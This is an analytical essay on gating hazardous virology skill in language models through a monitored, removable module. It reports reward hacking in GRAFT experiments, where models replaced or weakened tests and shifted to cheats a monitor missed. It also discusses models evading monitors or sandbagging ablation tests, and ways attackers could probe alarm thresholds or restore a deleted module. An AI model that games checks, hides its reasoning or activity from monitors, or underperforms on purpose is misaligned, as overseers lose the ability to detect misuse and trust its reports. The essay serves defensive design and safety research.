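A disguised request has ordinary wording but still requires the hazardous skill. If the model works out what the user wants and the module supplies the virology, the module's activity should rise at some point, perhaps only during the answer. Monitoring the whole exchange therefore catches more than monitoring the prompt alone. The request can still avoid the alarm if enough knowledge has leaked into the rest of the model to produce the answer, or if the disguise changes the form of the task so much that the module doesn't respond. Developers can check for this by measuring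 the module's activity on styles of request that they left out of training.

### Changed weights

Some companies let customers fine-tune a hosted model on their own data. Fine-tuning can move part of the skill outside the module while the alarm keeps running with its old threshold. The retraining tests on GRAM and SGTM suggest that this move would take about as much data as teaching the subject to a model that had never been trained on it.

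The developer still controls the training program, so it could measure module activity on the customer's data before training and freeze the general weights on any examples with high activity. It could also repeat the ablation test on the customer's version. Watts and Sokol warn in particular about letting untrusted users fine-tune the router, which could change when a hazardous module runs.

An alarm offers no protection once the full weights are public, because anyone who runs the model can leave out the monitoring program. Roland and colleagues suggest deleting hazardous modules before an open release, and Watts and Sokol suggest keeping the weights of those modules private.

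The developer of an open model would then want the deleted skill to be hard to restore. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) did more than filter medical text out of the training data. Between ordinary training steps, they used gradient ascent to change the weights so that the model got worse at predicting the unwanted text. A 1-billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times as much fine-tuning on medical papers as a model trained with filtering alone before it could predict them as well as an unfiltered model. Across the sizes they tested, larger models gave a better trade-off between this resistance and performance on the text they were meant to learn.

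A developer might adapt this for a monitored model by suppressing virology in the general weights while the module is switched off. That would target leakage directly, but Glarou and Jaggi did not test a model with a module. It might also damage ordinary medical knowledge that the general weights are supposed to keep.

### GRAFT and the effect of penalizing what a monitor finds

A developer's own training can also cause bypass if it rewards the model for low readings. The closest evidence comes from GRAFT (Gradient Routing Adapter Fine-Tuning), a method Ward and colleagues published in October 2026. They studied cheating rather than hazardous knowledge, and their monitor examined the model's output rather than its module activity.

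Their experiments mostly use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. If the scoring has a flaw, the model can learn to exploit it. A monitor might flag these exploits so that the program can lower their scores, but a monitor also misses some kinds of exploits.

In the main experiment, Qwen3-8B had to combine a few given numbers into an expression that equals a target, such as making 98 from 44, 19 and 35. It returned both a solution and the code to test it, and earned full reward if the solution passed that test. It could therefore cheat by replacing the test with one that always passes, deleting the rule that each number must appear exactly once, or substituting an easier problem. The monitor caught every case where the model used an always-passing test, but no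 cases of the other two cheats.

When trained with no countermeasure, the model learned to replace the test in most attempts. When Ward and colleagues penalized flagged attempts, the model stopped replacing the test and instead deleted the rule about the numbers in about 26% of attempts. A developer who relied on the monitor would have seen no cheating. The size of the penalty made little difference.

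GRAFT leaves the reward unchanged and uses the monitor to decide which weights learn from each attempt. Ward and colleagues froze the original model and added two small groups of neurons to every MLP, one to keep and one to remove later. Each training step worked as follows:

1. The model attempts the task with both groups switched on.
2. If the monitor doesn't flag the attempt, both groups learn from it.
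3. If the monitor flags it, only the removable group learns, and its update is twice as large.
4. The model also practises separate programming problems that offer no way to cheat, with the removable group switched off.

The doubling in the third step compensates for one of the two groups no longer learning. Without it, flagged behaviour would be trained more weakly than other behaviour, and the monitor would again act as a mild penalty. After training, Ward and colleagues ablated the removable group.

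| Qwen3-8B | Attempts with cheating |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 4.7% |
| Penalty on flagged attempts | about 26% |
| GRAFT without routing, after ablation | about 22% |
| GRAFT, after ablation | 1.6% |

Before ablation, the GRAFT model replaced the test in up to 38% of attempts. After ablation, it hardly cheated and solved 16 to 19 percentage points more of the problems than before reinforcement learning, depending on which of the paper's figures one uses. The version without routing had the same extra neurons but let both groups learn from everything, so routing accounts for most of the difference.

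The kinds of cheating the monitor missed never became common during GRAFT training. One likely reason is that the model already earned full reward from the kind the monitor caught, so it gained little by trying others. Ward and colleagues also consider absorption, but call their evidence for it weak. In exploratory experiments on small models, they did not find the clear separation in update sizes that Shilov and colleagues reported.

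Six simpler tasks with a 135-million-parameter model showed the same pattern. In one, the model answered questions such as what colour a banana is, and a flaw in the scoring gave extra reward for the words "indeed", "actually", "exactly" and "quite". The monitor flagged all of these except "indeed". With a penalty on flagged answers, the model learned to write "indeed" consistently. Discarding flagged answers instead of penalizing them also left high rates of undetected cheating across the six tasks.

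Ward and colleagues then trained Qwen3-32B on recordings of more capable models attempting programming tasks. Half of the recordings contained cheating, and the researchers labelled only a fifth of those. They then tested the models on 99 new tasks, with a prompt that told them to cheat. The GRAFT model never cheated. The original model and one trained only on honest recordings each cheated on about 30% of tasks, and GRAFT without routing cheated on about 80%. With an ordinary prompt, most of the models cheated on fewer than about 5% of tasks, and GRAFT had no clear advantage. Each method had only one training run, and the researchers chose at random which cheating recordings to label, whereas a real monitor tends to miss particular kinds of cheating.

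GRAFT can fail if the model cheats on every attempt, because it then never practises the real task. Useful skills can also end up in the removable group and be lost when it is removed, and GRAFT often performed worse on the intended task than a penalty did. What the removable group learns from flagged cheating may not carry over to cheating the monitor misses. In an arithmetic task with the same four rewarded words, GRAFT worked when the monitor caught "indeed" and missed the other three. When Ward and colleagues had the monitor catch those three and miss "indeed", the model still cheated about 60% of the time.

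When the prompt had the same layout as in training, switching on the removable group also made Qwen3-8B cheat more on other programming problems, including in a way that was impossible in the original task. In four of five variants with a less familiar layout, cheating stayed within about two percentage points of the original rate. A virology module might likewise respond well to familiar forms of text and poorly to others, including disguised requests, although Ward and colleagues measured behaviour and not the activity of the neurons.

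### From cheating to module activity

It is tempting to conclude that a penalty on module activity would teach a model to do virology without its module. An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose a model trains on virology tasks with the reward

reward = success − λ · a(x)

The model succeeds 80% of the time with the module, at an activity of 0.5, and 45% of the time without it, at an activity of 0. The average rewards are 0.80 − 0.5λ with the module and 0.45 without it, so training favours answers that avoid the module once λ is above 0.7. Each success without the module then strengthens the general weights that produced it. The leaked skill is analogous to the kinds of cheating that Ward and colleagues' monitor missed.

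This analogy could fail in either direction. Qwen3-8B already deleted the rule about the numbers in 1.6% of attempts before reinforcement learning, so training only had to make an existing behaviour more common. In a well-localized model, the general weights may produce hardly any good virology answers to reinforce, and rewarding success doesn't supply the missing facts. Doing virology without the relevant knowledge is also much harder than switching from one way of cheating to another.

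A penalty on module activity can act more directly than a penalty on flagged attempts. Reinforcement learning can reward undetected cheating only after the model happens to try it. If the developer adds module activity to the loss, the gradient gives the change to each weight that would lower it. Training might then weaken the signal while the skill stays in the module.

Ward and colleagues also chose tasks in which they knew penalties would fail, so their results don't show how often penalties fail in practice. The results are good evidence that optimizing against an imperfect monitor can make its readings misleading, but they don't show how much virology would move out of a module.

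### Would the skill move or get worse?

Fine-tuning with a penalty for routing to the labelled expert, one of the experiments Watts and Sokol propose, would test whether the skill can move elsewhere. They predict that the skill would get worse instead, and describe the experiment as a worst case that real training should never resemble.

The silent-module argument supports the prediction at the start of fine-tuning, when a model that avoids the module has only the ablated model's skill. After that, if the general weights are frozen, the skill cannot move into them. If they are trainable but the tasks contain little virology, the model would have to learn most of the subject by trial and error. But if the fine-tuning data includes thousands of worked virology answers, the general weights can learn the skill from them, and the penalty encourages this. The prediction therefore seems reasonable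 for short runs with little specialist material, and doubtful for long runs with a lot of it.

Watts and Sokol describe two possible results, in which the skill either disappears or relocates. There is also a third, in which the module keeps doing the work but produces a lower reading. Telling them apart requires an ablation test after the fine-tuning as well as before it. Suppose the model originally scores 80% with the module and 45% without it:

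| After the penalty, module on | After the penalty, module off | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 46% | The skill got worse, as predicted |
| 78% | 75% | The skill moved into the general weights |
| 78% | 45% | The module still holds the skill, but its reading fell |

The second row would refute the prediction, provided that module activity had also fallen below the alarm threshold. The researchers would need a control model with the same fine-tuning but no penalty, because training on the data alone might store some virology knowledge in the general weights. If the control's ablated score also rose to 75%, the penalty would not be the cause. The third row would not refute the prediction about the skill, but the alarm would be as useless as in the second.

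These scores should come from new questions, because the model might have memorized answers from the fine-tuning data. Testers should first try to elicit the skill from both ablated models, because an ordinary test might miss a skill that has moved. The skill might also move only partly, so testers should repeat the test with several penalty strengths and training lengths.

### Never training on the alarm's readings

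This risk is why Watts and Sokol's rule is that developers should never penalize a model for setting off the alarm. Penalties on routing should instead depend on how the data or task is labelled. For example, a developer may train the virology module to stay inactive on text labelled as a recipe, but should not train it to stay inactive because it triggered the alarm.

This distinction is useful, but label-based penalties carry some of the same risk. The penalty λ · a(x) on general text, described earlier, lowers the number the alarm monitors and can push unlabelled virology into the general weights. Watts and Sokol also suggest a small reward for skipping specialist modules, which is harder to reconcile with their rule. As they describe it, the reward doesn't depend on a label, so the model would also earn it by answering a virology question without the virology module. Limiting the reward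 to tasks labelled as ordinary would remove most of this conflict.

The rule also has to cover indirect pressure. A developer who discards every training example that sets off the alarm is still selecting for low activity, and filtering worked badly in the small GRAFT tasks. Choosing between finished models has a similar effect. Ward and colleagues found that a developer choosing among the conventionally trained models, and seeing only the reward and the monitor's flags, would deploy one that cheated on 28% of attempts.

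Following the rule has several costs:

- Alarms that reveal real misuse would make good examples for teaching the model to refuse, but the developer has to find such examples in another way.
- The developer can't train away false alarms directly. It has to correct the labels, change the threshold or improve the measure of activity.
- The teams that train the model and choose which version to release can't use the alarm's readings as a target, which means keeping those readings separate and giving up a convenient measure of progress.

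GRAFT suggests a way to recover some of the lost information. When the alarm goes off during later training, the developer could let only the virology module learn from that example. The general weights would not learn the virology, and the model would get no extra reward for keeping the module's activity low. But this wouldn't teach the model to refuse, and it would miss the examples in which the model relied on virology skill that had leaked outside the module.

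Ward and colleagues suggest that a developer with several monitors use some for rewards and others for routing. Similarly, a developer could train against a separate classifier for harmful answers and keep the module alarm out of training. This would protect the alarm only partially if it and the classifier usually respond to the same text, because training that lowers the classifier's score would often lower the alarm's too.

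### Deliberate avoidance

Training can reduce module activity if lower readings earn more reward, even when the model has no information about the alarm. A model that has this information, from its instructions or its training text, could also deliberately keep module activity low to avoid detection. Searches of the literature up to November 2026 found no demonstration of this deliberate avoidance with a designated module.

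OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra can evade chain-of-thought monitors when told to. That involves leaving something out of a written explanation, whereas evading the module alarm would involve controlling which weights contribute to the answer. Watts and Sokol expect that models trained for compartmentalization would find it very difficult to control their weights' contributions, but they have not tested this.

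A model might still have some indirect control over its module. It could choose an approach that relies on general chemistry, split a task into parts, or pass the specialist work to another program. The same kinds of bypass can also arise by accident or from an attacker. The silent-module limit applies to any bypass that runs inside the model, even if the model has perfect control over its module.

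Developers have to measure this limit, and a model that recognized the ablation test could deliberately do badly on it, which researchers call sandbagging. The developer would then set the limit too low. Watts and Sokol give sandbagging as a reason to prevent leakage during training rather than rely on finding it afterwards. Fine-tuning the ablated model on virology should make skill harder to hide, but it may not reveal all of it.

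Researchers could look for deliberate avoidance by giving a complete model the same virology tasks with and without a description of the alarm. If the module's activity fell only when the description was present, while accuracy stayed the same, the model would be changing its computation in response to the alarm. Low activity in both conditions would point to leakage or training pressure, but it would not rule out deliberate avoidance, because the model's training data might have included a description of the alarm.

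## Deciding whether to watch the module or remove it

Once a developer has trained and tested a virology module, the developer has to decide who gets to use it. The developer can delete the module for everyone, switch it on only for vetted users, leave it on and review the alarms, or leave it on and disable it whenever the alarm goes off.

Deleting the module hurts specialists most, because vaccine researchers lose access to it just as attackers do. Ordinary users also lose any harmless biology that training stored there. However, the operator no longer has alarms to review or privileged accounts to protect. If localization is imperfect, part of the skill remains elsewhere in the model, where any user can still reach it, and the operator has no module activity to monitor for signs of its use.

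Vetted access gives the skill back to specialists who can prove who they are. Those who can't, such as an independent researcher or a laboratory whose certificates the company doesn't recognize, are no better off than under deletion. Unvetted users still have the leaked skill, and anyone who steals a vetted account gets all of it.

If the operator only watches the module, specialists lose only some privacy, since a reviewer may read flagged conversations. The risk falls on the possible victims of misuse, because the attacker usually has the answer before anyone reads the alarm. Any hazardous skill that has leaked outside the module also never shows up in the record of the module's activity.

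Switching the module off when the alarm fires interrupts specialists who are using it for legitimate work. A cook whose recipe sets off a false alarm should barely notice, provided the model still handles ordinary tasks well without the module. Any hazardous skill that leaked into the rest of the model remains available after the module is off.

Entanglement can leave a lot of harmless biology in the module. Deleting the module then takes useful biology away from everyone, while watching it produces more false alarms. Strong entanglement is therefore one of the better reasons to watch a module instead of deleting it.

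### How removal and monitoring fail

Leakage weakens both approaches, but a failed alarm can expose much more of the hazardous skill than an imperfect removal. In the earlier virology test, the model scored 80% with its module and 45% without it. Deleting the module limits an attacker to the 45% model, however clever the request, while a failed alarm gives them access to the 80% model.

The capped-model test limits the damage an attacker can do while keeping the module's activity below the alarm threshold. In the example, nobody could score more than 58% that way. But if the monitoring program crashes, an engineer enters the wrong threshold, or a reviewer mistakes an attacker for a vaccine researcher, the attacker has the uncapped model, which scores 80%. Watts and Sokol suggest that monitors using little enough compute to leave on all the time might have prevented the July 2026 incident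 in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

For a skill whose worst misuse nobody can undo, such as making a pathogen more dangerous, this asymmetry favours removal. But monitoring lets legitimate users keep the skill and gives the operator a record of attempts. The record is most useful against someone who needs many answers. If each request had an independent 10% chance of escaping the alarm, only one attacker in 100,000 would escape it five times in a row. Real misses are unlikely to be independent, though, since a disguise that works once will probably work again.

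An operator could also record attempts to use the skill without supplying it. In a GRAM model, the program could compute the virology module's contribution at each layer and record its size, but leave it out of the layer's output. Unvetted users would get the ablated model, and the operator could still detect their virology questions. The alarm would need a new threshold, because removing the module's contributions from earlier layers would change its activity in later ones. Nobody appears to have tried this, and an ordinary probe for virology might produce much the same record.

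### One million requests under each choice

The earlier example had 1,000,000 requests, of which ten were misuse and 2,000 were legitimate specialist work. The alarm detected 90% of skill use and went off on 0.1% of ordinary requests. Suppose the operator has vetted the people who send 80% of the specialist requests, and one of the ten misuse requests comes from a stolen vetted account. In the table, a request loses the module if the module is off for any part of the answer.

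| Choice | Specialist requests that lose the module | Misuse requests answered with the module | Alarms to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete it | 2,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Switch it on for vetted users | 400 | 1 | 0 |
| Leave it on and watch | 0 | 10, of which 9 raise an alarm | 2,807 |
| Leave it on and switch it off at the alarm | 1,800 | 1 | None required |

Switching the module off when the alarm fires does badly. It lets 200 specialist requests and one misuse request through with the module on, whereas vetting lets through 1,600 specialist requests and one misuse request. The alarm detects the skill equally well in specialist and misuse requests, so it blocks the same share of each. The operator would get the same numbers by giving the module to a random tenth of all virology requests. The alarm does give the operator a record of nine misuse attempts, and the requests it misses are probably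 those that used the module least.

An operator can combine monitoring and removal by switching the module off only when an unvetted account sets off the alarm. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) describes a theoretical design of this kind. When the model starts to answer a virology question and activates its virology expert, an outside program detects the activation, checks the user's permissions, and stops the model if the user isn't authorized. Wybitul argues that an attacker who kept the expert inactive would lose the knowledge stored in it. This is the same as the silent-module argument, so leakage limits it too.

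In the example, this combination would take the module away from 360 specialist requests instead of 400. It would also let through about 1.9 misuse requests instead of one, because a tenth of the other nine would get through along with the request from the stolen account. That keeps the module on for about 44 more specialist requests per extra misuse request, far fewer than the 200 in the whole population. The ratio is worse because vetting has moved most specialists out of the unvetted group, so a virology request from an unvetted account is more likely to be misuse. Better vetting therefore weakens the case for leaving the module on for everyone else.

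In the next table, the share of specialist requests that come from vetted accounts differs by row. Every row includes the one stolen account except the first, where nobody is vetted.

| Vetted share | Requests that lose the module if only vetted users have it | Requests that lose it if the alarm switches it off for unvetted users | Alarms from unvetted accounts | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
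| 0% | 2,000 | 1,800 | 2,807 | 140 hours |
| 50% | 1,000 | 900 | 1,906 | 95 hours |
| 80% | 400 | 360 | 1,366 | 68 hours |
| 95% | 100 | 90 | 1,096 | 55 hours |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 1,006 | 50 hours |

Vetting more users can't cut review time much below 50 hours, because the 998 false alarms on ordinary requests don't depend on vetting. The number of stolen or fraudulent accounts would probably also rise above one. If looser rules raised the vetted share from 80% to 95% and admitted one more attacker, the operator would accept one misuse in exchange for 300 specialist requests.

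Vetting users can be cheap. Wybitul estimates that a one-time identity check costs under $2 per user, and would require an existing professional certificate, such as a biosafety qualification, for the riskiest subjects. Even a badly calibrated system that demanded verification for every question about pathogens would affect an estimated 0.85% of queries. Wybitul acknowledges that certificates are not available in every country and that linking real identities to requests risks surveillance.

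### Switching off in the middle of an answer

Suppose the alarm goes off 200 tokens into an answer, and the module is switched off before token 201. What the module contributed to the first 200 tokens remains in the text and in the stored attention states, the numbers that attention saves for each token so that the model doesn't have to recompute them. In a GRAM model, the first layer's states come from the tokens alone, but the states in every later layer depend on what the module added in earlier layers. The general weights can still use virology information from those states after the module is off.

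The operator could keep the text and recompute the states with the module off. This removes the module's contribution to the states, but the half-finished protocol stays in the context, much as if the user had pasted it in, and the ablated model might be able to complete it. To remove both, the operator has to discard the unfinished answer and restart from the question.

Whether a full restart is needed depends on when the alarm goes off:

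- On the question, before any answer: recompute the states for the question. There is no text to discard.
- During the answer: discard the answer, including any hidden reasoning, and recompute the states.
- After earlier answers that also used the module: discard those too, or begin a new conversation.
- On a request that a reviewer recognizes as harmless: switch the module back on and continue.

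For an AI agent, "text" includes notes and files it wrote while the module was on. A restart can't reverse commands the agent has already run.

The alarm also cannot take back words the user has already read. The operator could hold back the most recent tokens until the alarm has had time to respond. Continuous virology text sets off the running-sum alarm from the earlier example at the ninth token. If the module is active on only one token in four, the alarm takes until about the 57th. A buffer of 60 tokens would cover both cases but would briefly delay every answer.

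Anthropic faces part of this problem when a safety classifier stops one Claude model and another takes over. Its *Refusals and fallback* describes two procedures for developers. If the service sends the answer all at once, it drops the partial output and the second model starts over. If the service streams the answer, the second model continues from the partial text but doesn't receive the first model's reasoning. Continuing would be a poor choice after a late module alarm, because the partial text could contain most of the hazardous answer.

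The module should usually stay off for the rest of the conversation, because turning it back on for the next message would make it process the old virology question again. Anthropic's service sends later requests in such a conversation directly to the second model for about an hour.

### When the user notices the switch

If the operator removes the module when the alarm goes off, the model's virology answers suddenly get worse, so an attacker can tell that the request triggered the alarm. The attacker can then reword the request until the answers no longer get worse, and so find the alarm's threshold.

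Hiding the change causes other problems. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that altered answers to suspected distillation attempts without telling users. Distillation is the use of a model's answers to train a competing model. Researchers objected that hidden degradation could distort their evaluations, and WinBuzzer (2026) reported that Anthropic apologized and made the safeguard visible. It also noted that visible safeguards may be easier to probe. Fortune (2026) quoted former Anthropic researcher Behnam Neyshabur parodying a model that helps with Alzheimer's research while "becoming a bit dumb" about the AI part.

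A visible notice that the answer has been weakened seems better for a virology module. A laboratory that unknowingly received a weaker answer could waste months or make a dangerous mistake. The notice also gives an attacker limited benefit if the skill is well localized, because a request that doesn't activate the module gets little help from that skill. The notice helps an attacker more if some of the skill lies outside the module.

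The operator can also make probing expensive. Anthropic charges for requests that its biology classifier blocks before any output, which it says is meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. It doesn't charge for cybersecurity requests blocked at the same stage. The biology classifier is among those with the fewest false positives, so fewer innocent users are charged by mistake.

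### Graded responses

Only about 0.3% of the alarms in the example are misuse, so stopping the model at every alarm would be far too harsh. Watts and Sokol list milder responses, several of which appear in this table:

| Response | Effect on the user | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Log the alarm | None at the time | A vetted account doing its usual work |
| Closer review | Possible delay, less privacy | An unusual pattern, or activity just above the threshold |
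| Require permission for tool use | Interrupted automation | An agent about to run a command or contact another system |
| Switch to a weaker model | Worse answers | A strong alarm from an unvetted account |
| Halt | The task ends | Repeated alarms, or a hazardous module active alongside experts for deception |

Wybitul would tie the response to the system's confidence. The system would refuse in clear cases and tell the user what verification they need, but in borderline cases it would add logging and a safety review before answering. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), which concerns access for cyber defenders, also suggests restricting a general model to particular defensive functions, so that defenders could keep some help without getting the whole skill.

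A graded system can interrupt far fewer harmless requests. In the base-rate example, suppose the operator logged all 2,807 alarms but switched the module off only for the 148 that also failed the second check. This would interrupt about 140 harmless requests instead of about 2,800, but the number of misuse requests handled with the module on would rise from 1 to 1.9.

Anthropic mostly switches to a weaker model. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, classifiers check every request to Fable 5 and 5.1, along with any files, search results and memory the model reads. When a classifier blocks a request, the service runs it again on an Opus model, currently Opus 5 for biology and Opus 4.8 for offensive cybersecurity. The user sees a notice, and a label shows which model answered. Users can choose to have the conversation pause instead of switching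 models. Opus 5 has its own safeguards, and higher-risk requests to it either go to a still weaker model or get no answer, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

Fable 5's safeguards have greatly restricted legitimate biologists. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) acknowledges that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. An August update cut biology-related switches to Opus 5 by about 85% in the company's tests, but queries on virology, toxicology and molecular design were still switched, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional biology research.

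A module could make this less disruptive. Roland and colleagues point out that controlling access by whole model gives a user either every capability or a model that is weaker at everything. The vaccine researcher whose question goes to Opus 5 also loses Fable 5's better programming and statistics. Turning off the virology module instead would let the researcher keep those skills, to the extent that they are stored outside the module.

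Switching to a weaker fallback model also has advantages. The fallback model computes its own attention states, so the first model's hidden contribution can't carry over. The developer can also test the fallback model directly, without relying on localization. To find out whether removing the module would be at least as safe, the developer could give the ablated model and the fallback model the same virology test, with equal effort to elicit the skill from each.

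A classifier's boundary is also easier to move. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity, partly because the company began to allow software vulnerability discovery while still blocking exploit development. A cybersecurity module would probably be active during both tasks.

Vetted organizations can use Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes as the same underlying model as Fable 5.2. Anthropic combines this vetted access with safety monitoring, for which it keeps customers' data for 30 days by default. A module alarm could play a similar role to this monitoring.

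### Access control built into the model

Researchers worked on modular access control before GRAM, mainly to protect private data. *Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture* (Tiwari, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) considers a company whose engineers are each allowed to see only some of its code. A model trained on all the code could reveal one team's work to another. If the code were divided into m collections, a separate model for every combination of permissions would require up to 2ᵐ models.

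They trained one expert on each collection and let the program choose only among experts that the user has permission to use. Their security condition, called non-interference, is

M_D(a, x) = M_D′(a, x) whenever D and D′ agree on every collection in a

Here D and D′ are two possible sets of training data, a is the list of collections the user may access, and x is the request. Changing the forbidden data must not change the probability of any answer. The condition also applies to the choice of experts, so a router trained on all the data would violate it. In tests with GPT-2 and OPT, two older language models, the design added at most 1.9% to the running time when the experts ran in parallel.

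GRAM's main experiment doesn't meet this condition, because the general weights learned from half of the virology batches. Switching the module off when the alarm fires can't fully meet it either, even with a clean restart, because the decision to switch depends on the module's activity and therefore on its training data.

*FLEXOLMO* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to organizations that can't share their data at all. Each organization trains an expert on its own data alongside a frozen public expert and frozen attention layers. It also trains one row of the router's weights, which determines when its expert runs. Putting these rows together combines the experts, and an organization can remove its data by deleting its expert and row. The largest model had 37 billion parameters, and the combined experts improved on the public model by an average of 41% across 31 tasks.

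In FlexOlmo, no shared weight learns from an organization's data, so removing that organization's expert removes all of the data's influence. This guarantee is stronger than GRAM's, but it covers a dataset rather than a skill. If the public model learned virology from the web, deleting an expert trained on a virology archive would leave that knowledge in place. FlexOlmo would also need changes before its routing could serve as an alarm. About 20 billion of its 37 billion parameters run on each token, so an expert probably often runs on text outside its subject.

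### Publishing the weights

Publishing the full weights of a model with a labelled module makes the alarm useless and also shows an attacker where the hazardous skill is. Each module in the main GRAM experiment had 49.2 million parameters in a model of 800 million. An attacker could concentrate fine-tuning on that small part, increase its output, or, in a model with a router, force tokens through it.

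Watts and Sokol raise a related concern about refusals. They cite the Large Language Lobotomy attack as a reason not to confine safety training to a few experts, especially in models with public weights. They also warn that if a model has a module for a dangerous personality, routing to it might be a one-step jailbreak.

Deleting the module before release avoids these problems, but any hazardous skills that leaked into the rest of the model are still released with it. A reader commented under the online essay *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering* that filtering was probably still better for open models, because gradient routing with partial labels seemed less effective. GRAM later resisted fine-tuning about as well as filtering did, but that test used complete labels and a limited attacker.

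A developer might also publish the ablated model and keep the module for its own vetted customers. It would then have to keep the module secret, because anyone who stole it could add it to the public weights and restore the complete skill. The file would be small. At two bytes per parameter, GRAM's virology module would take up about 98 megabytes. Publishing a model from a separate training run would prevent this kind of restoration, but the developer would have to pay for the second run that GRAM was meant to avoid.
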